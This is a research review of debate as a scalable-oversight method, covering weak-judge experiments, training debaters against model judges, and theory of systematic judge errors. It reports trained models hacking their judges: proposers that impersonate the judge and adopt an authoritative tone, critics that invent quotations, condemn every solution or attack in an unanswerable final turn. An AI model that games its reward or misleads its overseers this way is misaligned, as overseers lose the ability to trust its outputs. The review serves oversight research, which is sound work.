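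The sceptical prompt, which told the judge to check for itself, seems to have backfired because the weaker judge was not good enough at checking. In a sample of debates where both sides rightly said that a solution was correct, the judge invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and overruled both debaters. Kenton and colleagues had also found that asking weak judges to reason first could reduce accuracy.

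There is also reason to doubt that the successful judges were really checking the critic. In all three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's own. That is what one would expect from a judge that simply adopted the critic's verdict. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post they updated in June, the researchers compared the judges' recall, a measure of how often their verdicts are right, when the critic was right and when it was wrong:

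| Debater and judge | Recall when the critic is right | Recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Part of the drop is probably due to critics being wrong more often on harder problems. But the researchers write that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. The larger Qwen judge had worked through the problem in 98% of the correct verdicts that they reviewed, yet it did poorly when the critic was wrong, so this checking does not seem to have protected it. The judge and critic in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots.

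### Rebuttals and mathematics

The critic's first assessment provided nearly all of debate's benefit. In the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Arnesen and colleagues had found little benefit from rebuttal in hidden-passage debates, and Kenton and colleagues had found none from extra rounds on either kind of task. All these results concern how judges read existing transcripts. Training debaters to win against opponents who can rebut them could still discourage lying.

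The May paper left out mathematics because the available benchmarks check only the final answer. In trial debates, a critic had accepted a wrong answer after confirming the arithmetic and not the interpretation of the question. In another case the answer was right, but the critic had accepted a crucial step without verifying it, so the judge's approval would count as a success even though nobody had checked the argument. The June update added mathematics all the same, with more than 700 problems from three olympiad-level collections. Macro-F1 scores were:

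| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's first assessment | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair as successes because debate beat consultancy. Including these two, debate helped in five of the eight combinations of models and subject.

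Debate compares less favourably with showing the judge only the solution. Hearing the proposer defend its solution made all three judges worse, apparently by persuading them to approve wrong answers, and debate mostly undid that harm. Compared with the solution alone, full debate improved the larger Qwen judge by about 5 points, made no real difference to gpt-oss-20B, and made the smallest judge 5 points worse. A developer could have avoided the harm by not asking for a defence.

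This criticism does not apply to the successful code and puzzle experiments, where judges scored 15 to 19 points higher with debate than with the solution alone. However, the code figure comes from the original prompt, which lowered the judge's unaided score.

### Is the critic an opponent?

A commenter on the post objected that a critic who may agree is not an adversary. The commenter called the protocol "just a scaffolded grader", meaning a grader with extra machinery to help it, and argued that scalable oversight research needs to test the adversarial case.

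Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its position so that the comparison with open consultancy, where the consultant also argues for its own answer, would be fair. They plan to train models on both this game and the zero-sum version. In their zero-sum version, debaters would gain or lose points when they disagreed. When they agreed, both would lose points if they were wrong and receive nothing if they were right.

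That scheme would discourage a critic from approving everything, but the published experiments do not test it. No debater in them earned a reward, and the critic had no reason to mislead the judge. The experiments therefore show that a weak judge can benefit from a stronger model's honest criticism, but not whether the truth would win against a critic defending a falsehood. Such a critic could easily mislead judges that mostly adopt its verdict.

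The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate just because judges approve fewer solutions after a debate than after consultancy. The researchers calculated the macro-F1 judges would get by approving solutions at random, at the approval rates observed for the larger Qwen pair on code. It was 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about 1 point, compared with the 14 points they had found.

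They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions a judge approves minus the share of wrong solutions it approves. A judge that approves at random scores 0 on average, whatever its approval rate. In the earlier example, judge A scores 0 and judge B scores 0.29. Debate's advantage over consultancy remained significant in all five successful cases. The gains in plain accuracy were smaller: 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points for code and puzzles, and 2.5 to 5 for mathematics.

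All these problems have answers that a program can check, so the benefit may not carry over to messier work. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting sabotaged AI safety research.

### Experts who try to agree

If weak judges gain mainly from a stronger model's honest opinion, making the models argue could be a mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative based on human mediation. Two expert models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the specific premise or step that causes the disagreement. Each then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads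 it and answers the question.

The researchers compared this with double consultancy and with a debate in which each expert had to keep defending its first answer. They used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two experts had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Help for the judge | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
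|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert's own first answers | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate raised accuracy by 30 points over the unaided judge, but a judge picking at random between the two experts' answers would have scored 50%. On average, then, debate helped these judges by giving them two answers, one of them right, but did not help them choose the right one. GPT-4o-mini scored 64% and 69% on graduate-level science, while both judges scored between 33% and 44% on the hardest set, drawn from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

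In these debates, unlike most of the earlier ones, both sides had arrived at their answers independently. The debater with the wrong answer probably believed it and could give its actual reasoning. Being right seems to have given a debater little advantage with weak judges when its opponent was sincerely wrong.

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judge and dataset. In the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges on each dataset by how well they did alone. The weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that weak judges find it easier to verify an agreed answer than to choose between sophisticated arguments, and that stronger judges can learn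 from the conflict.

However, the judges seem to have verified very little. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the experts agreed on the right answer. On average, a judge would have done slightly better by always trusting the better expert's first answer, though a developer would need to know which expert was better.

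Disagreement resolution thus avoids the problem of a weak judge by giving the judge almost nothing to decide. The researchers assume the experts are honest and warn of "agreement traps", in which both experts agree on a wrong answer. If two dishonest models agreed on a falsehood, a judge that accepts every consensus would approve it. An opponent required to disagree would at least show the judge that there was something to dispute.

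## What happens when debaters are trained against the judge

A developer who adopted debate would train models on the judge's verdicts, which would test the judge much harder than most experiments so far have. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score. If exploiting a weakness in the judge is easier than solving the task, a model will probably learn to exploit it over long training, even if it almost never did so at the start.

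*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an early version of this test in 2024, but it assigned each debater an answer to defend, so only the judge's accuracy could improve. In several later experiments, a proposer wrote its own solution to a problem. Researchers could then measure the proposer's accuracy (the share of its solutions that are correct) separately from the judge's accuracy in telling correct solutions from wrong ones. A developer who plans to use the trained proposer cares mainly about the proposer's accuracy.

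### Training on a judge's opinion alone

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on an AI model's judgments. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong without a critic. Zhou trained a small Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics problems. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and training favoured the kind of answer it accepted. It had to answer without showing its working, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers to the test problems, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same method but rewarded correct answers, approval did not rise in this way.

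Some simple algebra shows when a judge is most exposed. Suppose a share *a* of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones and rejects a share *m* of the right ones. The share it accepts then exceeds the share that is correct by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

The gap can never exceed 1 − *a*, the share of wrong answers, so a model that makes many mistakes has more chances to fool its judge. In Zhou's main experiment, the limit was 79 percentage points and the gap reached 74. When the model could show its working and began at 84% correct, the gap was only 9 points.

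Judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted a larger share of the model's wrong answers after it was trained. A Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%, and a Llama model accepted 57%, up from 48%. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all to accept an answer still accepted 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%. A jury of different models may therefore be a weaker defence against judge hacking than some theorists hope.

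Zhou found that the judge accepted only about 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. But this remedy works only on problems the judge can solve, and in debate the critic is supposed to make up for what the judge cannot work out alone.

### Adding a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a Google DeepMind team published in August 2026, tests whether a critic can protect a judge during training. Each round of training works as follows:

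1. The proposer reasons privately about a competition-style mathematics problem, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short reply, of at most 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*, so if six verdicts favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
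5. An update makes the higher-scoring behaviour in each role more likely. The judge never changes.

One model plays both the proposer and the critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 67% of the held-out test problems. The model in training, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The team chose this pairing because it expects developers to use current models to judge the next generation. Developers would need model judges because many tasks have no automatic check, and some attempts run to millions of tokens, too long for people to review quickly.

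For comparison, the team trained the same model with the judge but no critic. It also trained a copy with rewards for correct final answers, to estimate how much the model could improve with a perfect judge. The other runs used the answer key only to measure the results.

### Measuring a judge that is losing its grip

The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts match the truth. It runs from −1 to 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge approves, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects, then

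MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

Here is an invented example, in which the proposer writes 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions both before and after it learns to fool the judge:

| | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Proposer's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
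| After | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 74% | 0.29 |

The proposer's reward rose by 20 points although its solutions did not improve. The judge's accuracy fell by only 10 points because most solutions were correct, but its Matthews correlation coefficient halved.

Without a critic, the DeepMind runs followed this pattern. Reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer's accuracy improved at first, peaked early and then declined. With a critic, MCC held up for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on the held-out problems was as follows:

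| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The team describes this as recovering 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the difference between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers, and the critic closed this share of it:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

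The percentage represents a gain of only 2.1 points, and it is sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single run. It would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that their analysis is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

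They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, and they are probably right. They needed the answer key to find each run's peak. A developer without one would not know when to stop training, and training on the judge alone becomes harmful if it continues too long.

This is harder to interpret because the proposer changed more slowly in the debate run. To keep two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The slower change might by itself have delayed the proposer's discovery of the judge's weaknesses, and comparing the runs at equal numbers of steps cannot separate this from the critic's effect.

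### What the models learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer exploited the judge openly. It impersonated the judge or an opponent, wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. About 90% of its solutions contained impersonation 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. During the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

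In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds new ones. The secretary has typed letter 8 of 9 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first in the afternoon, got 128, and added reassurances that its logic was sound. The judge approved the solution, but the boss could deliver letter 9 after the secretary has typed other letters that afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch.

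The proposer did not develop the same habits in debate, although it still took shortcuts. Critiques sometimes worked as intended. In another problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression, which required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. It checked a condition on the cubic's derivative and wrongly assumed that was enough. The critic briefly pointed out that the cubic has only one real root at the supposed minimum, and the judge rejected the solution.

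The critic also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. In most runs the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution. The critic behaved the same way under different instructions.

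Reward also overrode the proposer's instructions. When the researchers told it to give convincing wrong answers, it did so at first, but with training it went back to solving the problems, and its peak accuracy was similar to that in ordinary runs. Apparently, it was easier to win approval by solving a problem than by defending a deliberate error. The researchers call this a mild test because they had only instructed the model to mislead. They have not tested a model that learned to deceive through training.

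Tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The gap between reward on training problems and on held-out ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from the answer key. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. These systematic errors make judge hacking possible, and a model may learn to use a trick everywhere after it works on only a few problems.

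### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

In a second set of runs, the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer began to fool this judge sooner than it had the standard one. Adding a critic slowed this, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With both, training with the weakened judge produced a proposer nearly as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critic alone. The rebuttal didn't help the standard judge, because a critique was already enough to maintain its performance.

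This is the best evidence so far that replies can matter. Rebuttals had added little in hidden-passage debates, and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them when nothing was hidden, but neither result came from comparing debaters trained with rebuttals to debaters trained without them. A weak judge may also need a reply more than a judge that can check the critic's claims.

The critic invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer's rebuttals used capital letters and made accusations too. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details after a rebuttal, and the proposer's first solutions improved. Two unreliable debaters still seem able to direct a judge towards what matters, but the team does not know how this happened.

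### Keeping the critic from winning too easily

The DeepMind results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The paper concludes that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on the work, adds that the critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt to the proposer's solution, while the proposer must write a solution that will withstand any critique.

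A word limit reduces that advantage but also restricts honest critics. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a judge who cannot understand a brief objection may approve the solution. The critic also became more aggressive at 150 words than at the lower limits and occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. A developer would therefore have to find a suitable limit for each task and judge, probably without an answer key to check the results against.

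*RLAC* (2025) restrains the critic in another way. It also trains a critic alongside the model that writes the answers, but an external validator checks each failure the critic alleges, such as a factual error or a case that a program does not handle. The method improved factual accuracy in text and correctness in code. However, it requires claims that can be checked without relying on a persuadable judge, which may not be possible in many of the tasks debate was proposed for.

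The DeepMind team also tested whether a critic could learn to lead the judge to the truth. It kept a fixed set of solutions and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. In one run, the critic only had to say whether each solution was correct, and it learned to do this well. In the other, it earned a reward for convincing the judge of the right verdict, either by defending the solution or by attacking it, and it improved only slowly.

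This result is the study's most direct evidence against the honest-judge assumption. The model could learn which solutions were right, and its reward depended on the judge reaching the truth, yet it struggled to persuade the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. It may also have mattered that the judge rules on the final answer and not on the reasoning, so an obvious mistake in a solution does not determine the verdict. The judge may still have to work out the answer itself, which is much harder than confirming one faulty step.

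### A critic that learned to condemn everything

Researchers in MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, ran a similar experiment on problems from MATH, an older set of competition questions. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the smaller judge, debate produced better proposers than training without a critic, but worse ones than training on correct answers. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as judge, the methods gave similar results.

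In runs where the critic spoke twice, however, the small judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, and its overall accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotional language, regardless of the solution's quality. It also learned to approve of a solution in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The larger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly and less severely.

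The evidence that debate improved the proposer is weak because it comes from a single random seed and the researchers put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison. The judge's decline is better supported, since it appeared with both judges and matches what the DeepMind team saw before it limited the critic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* treats both projects as evidence that debate is promising for training but lists judge exploitation as an unsolved problem.

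### Selecting critiques instead of training the critic

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, approximated them in 2026 by selecting from a large pool of existing outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is more than 52,000 outputs per problem, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model then judged the results.

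Selection imitates pressure to win. If an imaginary proposer draws *n* of the *N* solutions at random, with replacement, and keeps the one the judge likes best, the solution ranked *k* from the bottom is chosen with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. With the ranking reversed, the same formula selects the critiques that most lower the judge's opinion of a solution. The researchers first apply this reversed version to each solution's critiques, to measure how well the solution holds up, and then select among the solutions. They can therefore strengthen either side separately without any training.

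The experiments used 28 problems that Sonnet usually got wrong. On programming problems with no critic, stronger selection made the proposer win more often but solve fewer problems. Adding a critic largely removed this effect on programming problems and on formal proofs in Lean. Adding rebuttals helped with programming and abstract puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate also did better than giving the proposer a longer thinking budget, so the benefit did not come just from using more text.

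Selecting stronger critiques, by contrast, made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. An ordinary critic told to attack worked about as well as one selected for winning. A follow-up analysis suggested that much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many critiques, which made the scores less noisy. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

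Two critiques of the same program show how selection could help and why it might not. The program was supposed to calculate how many moves a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network, but it used a formula fitted to a single example. One critic insisted that the formula was wrong but found no case where it failed, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic tried a network of three points in a row, starting from the middle, and said the right answer was 4 moves, while the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula does fail in this case, but the right answer is 5, since the walk takes one move to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge apparently did not notice the critic's arithmetic error.

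Arcadia's finding seems to conflict with the DeepMind team's. In preliminary DeepMind runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, and the team concluded that training both was essential. The findings probably differ because Arcadia used selection, which works on one problem at a time, whereas a proposer in training can learn a trick that works against a fixed critic and apply it to every problem. Arcadia acknowledges that its method cannot detect this, and that a better critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. With 28 problems, Arcadia could also have missed small benefits.

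### Debaters that barely learned

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on prover-estimator debate, a newer version of debate meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. An estimator assigns each a probability of being true, and the prover picks the one it thinks the estimator has misjudged most. The prover and estimator repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a reliable checker.

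Guan and Hou used questions from QuALITY and had larger commercial models check the final claims. Their prover and estimator were small Llama models, initially with 1 billion parameters. Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities and the prover for exposing inaccurate ones and reaching correct answers. Neither learned much, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

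Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives do not reliably translate into something models can learn, and that the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing. The first conclusion fits their results, at least for models of this size. The claim about exploitation is harder to accept, because a prover that barely changed during training cannot have learned much of a strategy. The transcripts suggest instead that the models were not really playing the game, since the prover's smaller claims were often unrelated to the claim it was supposed to break down.

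They also argue that the failure was structural rather than a matter of scale, but the experiment cannot show this. They had limited computing power, kept the debates shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The larger models that checked the final claims also gave noisy rewards. The study shows that this kind of debate is hard to set up with small models, but not what capable debaters would learn from it.

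### Why the results differ

The DeepMind team attributes its better results mainly to its choice of task, which left both the solutions and the critiques plenty of room to improve. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, so the MATS researchers made the task artificially harder by limiting how much the model could write.

Saturation might encourage bad critiques because, as the proposer improves, the critic has fewer real errors to find. If the judge were always right, a critic could win only against wrong solutions, which is one debate in four when the proposer is right 75% of the time and one in twenty at 95%. To win more often, the critic would have to mislead the judge, so the problem would get worse as training succeeds. The DeepMind proposers levelled off at around 75%, so those runs do not show what happens when errors become rare. Zhou's results suggest the opposite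 for proposers, which have the most to gain from fooling the judge when they are often wrong.

But saturation cannot explain all of these results. The MATS judge whose performance fell most was the small Llama model, which was far from perfect at the start. The stronger judge, which could already classify nearly all solutions correctly, declined less. The DeepMind team likewise found that its weakened judge was easier to sway. The judge's ability seems to matter in both projects, although the debaters, tasks and training methods also differed between the two.

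Speaking last probably matters too, since the MATS critic learned to save its attack for a turn that nobody could answer, and giving the proposer a final rebuttal helped DeepMind's weakened judge. But the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main runs, where the judge remained reliable for a long time. The critic seems able to exploit a final turn only when other conditions allow it.

The balance between the players is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because the DeepMind team saw the outcome change within its own project. Accuracy collapsed when critiques could be any length, but not when they were limited to 150 words. The MATS critics could write several times that much. DeepMind has not published a full comparison of runs with and without the limit, and nobody has tried such short critiques in the MATS experiment. Doing so would be a fairly simple test of this explanation.

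### Better answers from a worse judge

The MATS result raises the question of whether debate has succeeded if the proposer improves while the judge gets worse. The DeepMind team's blog post gives a reason to think it has. Developers would use only the proposer's first solution, so what the critic writes matters little as long as the solutions are correct. On this view, a critic that lies may still be doing its job, which is to attack every solution as hard as it can.

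A judge can become much less accurate without weakening the proposer's incentive to be right. Suppose it approves 60% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so being right raises the proposer's expected reward by 0.3. The critic then becomes harsher, and the judge approves only 35% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The proposer now loses more often, but being right still raises its expected reward by 0.3. If 80% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy has fallen from 62% to 47%. Arcadia likewise notes that an imperfect judge can still improve a model if its verdicts are informative on average.

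For the same reason, it matters which kind of mistake the judge makes. Approving wrong solutions rewards the proposer for being wrong, while rejecting correct ones mostly wastes effort, unless the judge rejects so many that the proposer no longer benefits from being right. This seems to have happened with DeepMind's unrestricted critics, since they won nearly every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

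A developer without an answer key would find it hard to tell these situations apart. The judge could be approving fewer solutions because the critic has become better at finding errors, because the proposer has become worse, or because the judge now believes false accusations. Checking some solutions by other means would help, but debate is meant for tasks where such checks are scarce. After training, a developer might also want to run a full debate on an important answer, and the judge's verdict would be of little use for deciding whether to trust it.

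The original case for debate required good solutions and also assumed that judges favour the truth when both sides argue well. In the MATS runs, critics who attacked correct solutions, and so argued for the false side, won more and more often. The runs therefore support the idea that debate can train a better proposer, but they count against the assumption about judges.

Finally, training the critic may affect the model that developers keep, because the same model plays both critic and proposer. The DeepMind team warns in its blog post that a model rewarded for getting around its supervision could develop a more general tendency to do so. The team hopes debate will prevent this by catching the proposer's bad behaviour, but as critic, the model sometimes earned rewards for bluffing and inventing errors. Training separate models for the two roles would reduce this risk, though it would take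 twice the memory. The team measured whether the proposer's answers were correct, but not whether practice at misleading a judge made the model less honest elsewhere.

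## What the results cannot show about superhuman debaters

GPT-4-Turbo judged 76% of Khan and colleagues' hidden-passage debates correctly. A judge could average that score on randomly chosen questions by having a 76% chance of being right on every question, or by always being right about 76 of 100 equally common kinds of question and always wrong about the other 24.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
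| Average accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five independent votes | 91% | 76% |
| Kinds of question on which a liar usually wins | None | 24 |

Voting removes most of judge A's mistakes. If each vote is right with probability *p*, at least three of five are right with probability

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²,

which is about 0.91 when *p* is 0.76. Five votes from judges like B are the same vote five times.

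The two judges would also train different debaters. Telling the truth is the better strategy on every question before judge A, but before judge B a debater does better by lying on 24 kinds of question, and with enough training it will probably learn which ones. The truthful side wins 76% of all debates under both judges, so a developer can't distinguish them by the judge's average accuracy or the truth's average win rate. To establish the honest-judge assumption, the developer also needs to know whether the judge's mistakes fall at random or cluster on particular questions.

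### Errors that voting cannot remove

Machine learning works well despite random errors in the training data. An image classifier can learn to recognise handwritten digits from a set with twenty random labels for every correct one, because the right label is still slightly more common than any single wrong one. But if the people labelling the images consistently called a 4 a 9, the classifier would learn to do the same.

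Some errors by human judges of debates look random. In Khan and colleagues' study, individual human judges were right 88% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right 98.6% of the time, and pooling up to six of their actual verdicts gave as much as 98%. Different people had evidently made mistakes on different questions. But nobody had trained those debaters to look for mistakes that people share, and voting did little for groups in which most people began with the same misconception.

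The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists several sources of systematic error in human training signals, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that developers rely on human judgments at every stage of alignment training but know little about how people make them. They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and checks that need expertise the supervisor lacks.

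A jury would help with only some of a single judge's weaknesses. Lapses of attention are partly random, so one juror may notice what another missed. But voting wouldn't remove a bias that most jurors share, and jurors who have never studied a subject may all miss the same error. Where jurors' values differ, a vote shows what most of them prefer, which may not be what a developer wanted to measure.

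### Assuming that some answers are wrong

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a form of debate that could tolerate such errors. In the theory, a complete argument is a branching computation, and a person answers a simple question at the end of each branch. Debate saves effort by following only part of this computation. Random mistakes in the answers need not matter, because the computation can include enough questions for them to average out. Repeating a question does not help with a systematic mistake, so the computation has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

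Irving's proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It then adds an extra rule to the debate.

1. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false.
2. Bob chooses which questions the judge cannot be trusted on. These may make up at most a fraction ε of all questions.
3. If the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.

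If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement would survive any set of errors of that size. Suppose Alice claims that a bridge is safe. If her case depends on one question about a weld, Bob can win by rejecting the judge's answer, even if the bridge is safe. If load tests, design calculations and inspection records each establish the point separately, Bob has to reject answers about all three and may exceed the limit. The rule protects against a judge's unknown blind spots, but Alice can't win when a true conclusion has only one fragile line of support.

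The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters might steer nearly every debate to questions within that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions their trained debaters reach. Developers would still have to show that people answer those questions well. The theory needs people's error rate on those questions, but most debate experiments used debaters that had never trained against the judge, and measured the accuracy of the final verdict instead.

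Bob also has to decide which of all possible questions to reject, which is too much to write down, so Irving adapts the cross-examination rule from the physics debates. The developer saves a copy of Bob at the start and asks it whether to reject each question, resetting it every time. Random test questions show whether the copy rejects too many. But the copy must work out a great deal in advance, and Irving was not sure how to avoid that.

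A commenter on the post raised a sharper objection. The commenter's example replaces the human with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Bob only has to reject the answers relevant to that program, a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Alice then loses unless she can prove the result without the oracle. The objection assumes that Bob chooses what to reject after hearing the question, which he does in the version with a saved copy.

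The commenter also asked how to measure ε on questions without known answers. A reply suggested giving expert teams more time to answer a sample of questions, then comparing their answers with ordinary judgments. It also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. That second method would set the safety margin by how large ε can be while still allowing useful progress, and people's true error rate might be higher.

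### What prover-estimator debate assumes

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Guan and Hou later tried to train. It addresses obfuscated arguments by requiring the estimator only to assign probabilities to the prover's smaller claims, not to identify which one is false.

The prime-number example from the physics debates shows how this helps. The estimator does not know which of the liar's 1,024 blocks contains a factor of *N*, so it can give each block a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with *N* not being prime. The prover cannot find the factor either, so it cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong. An honest debater no longer has to find the flaw to avoid losing.

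But the same defence works against some true claims. If *N* really is prime, every block should have a probability of 100%, and each of the estimator's figures is wrong by less than 0.1 percentage points. Errors that small are hard to expose, yet together they reverse the conclusion. The theory therefore assumes that the right answer is stable, meaning it does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. An argument with several independent lines of evidence is more likely to be stable than one with a thousand steps that all have to hold.

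Irving also stresses A-provability, the requirement that the first player knows how to answer the claims correctly. Without it, one could restate a problem in an algebraic form that always has plenty of independent evidence for the answer, and the argument would count as stable even if no debater could work out what the evidence showed. It is an open empirical question how often important questions have arguments that are both stable and within the debaters' ability.

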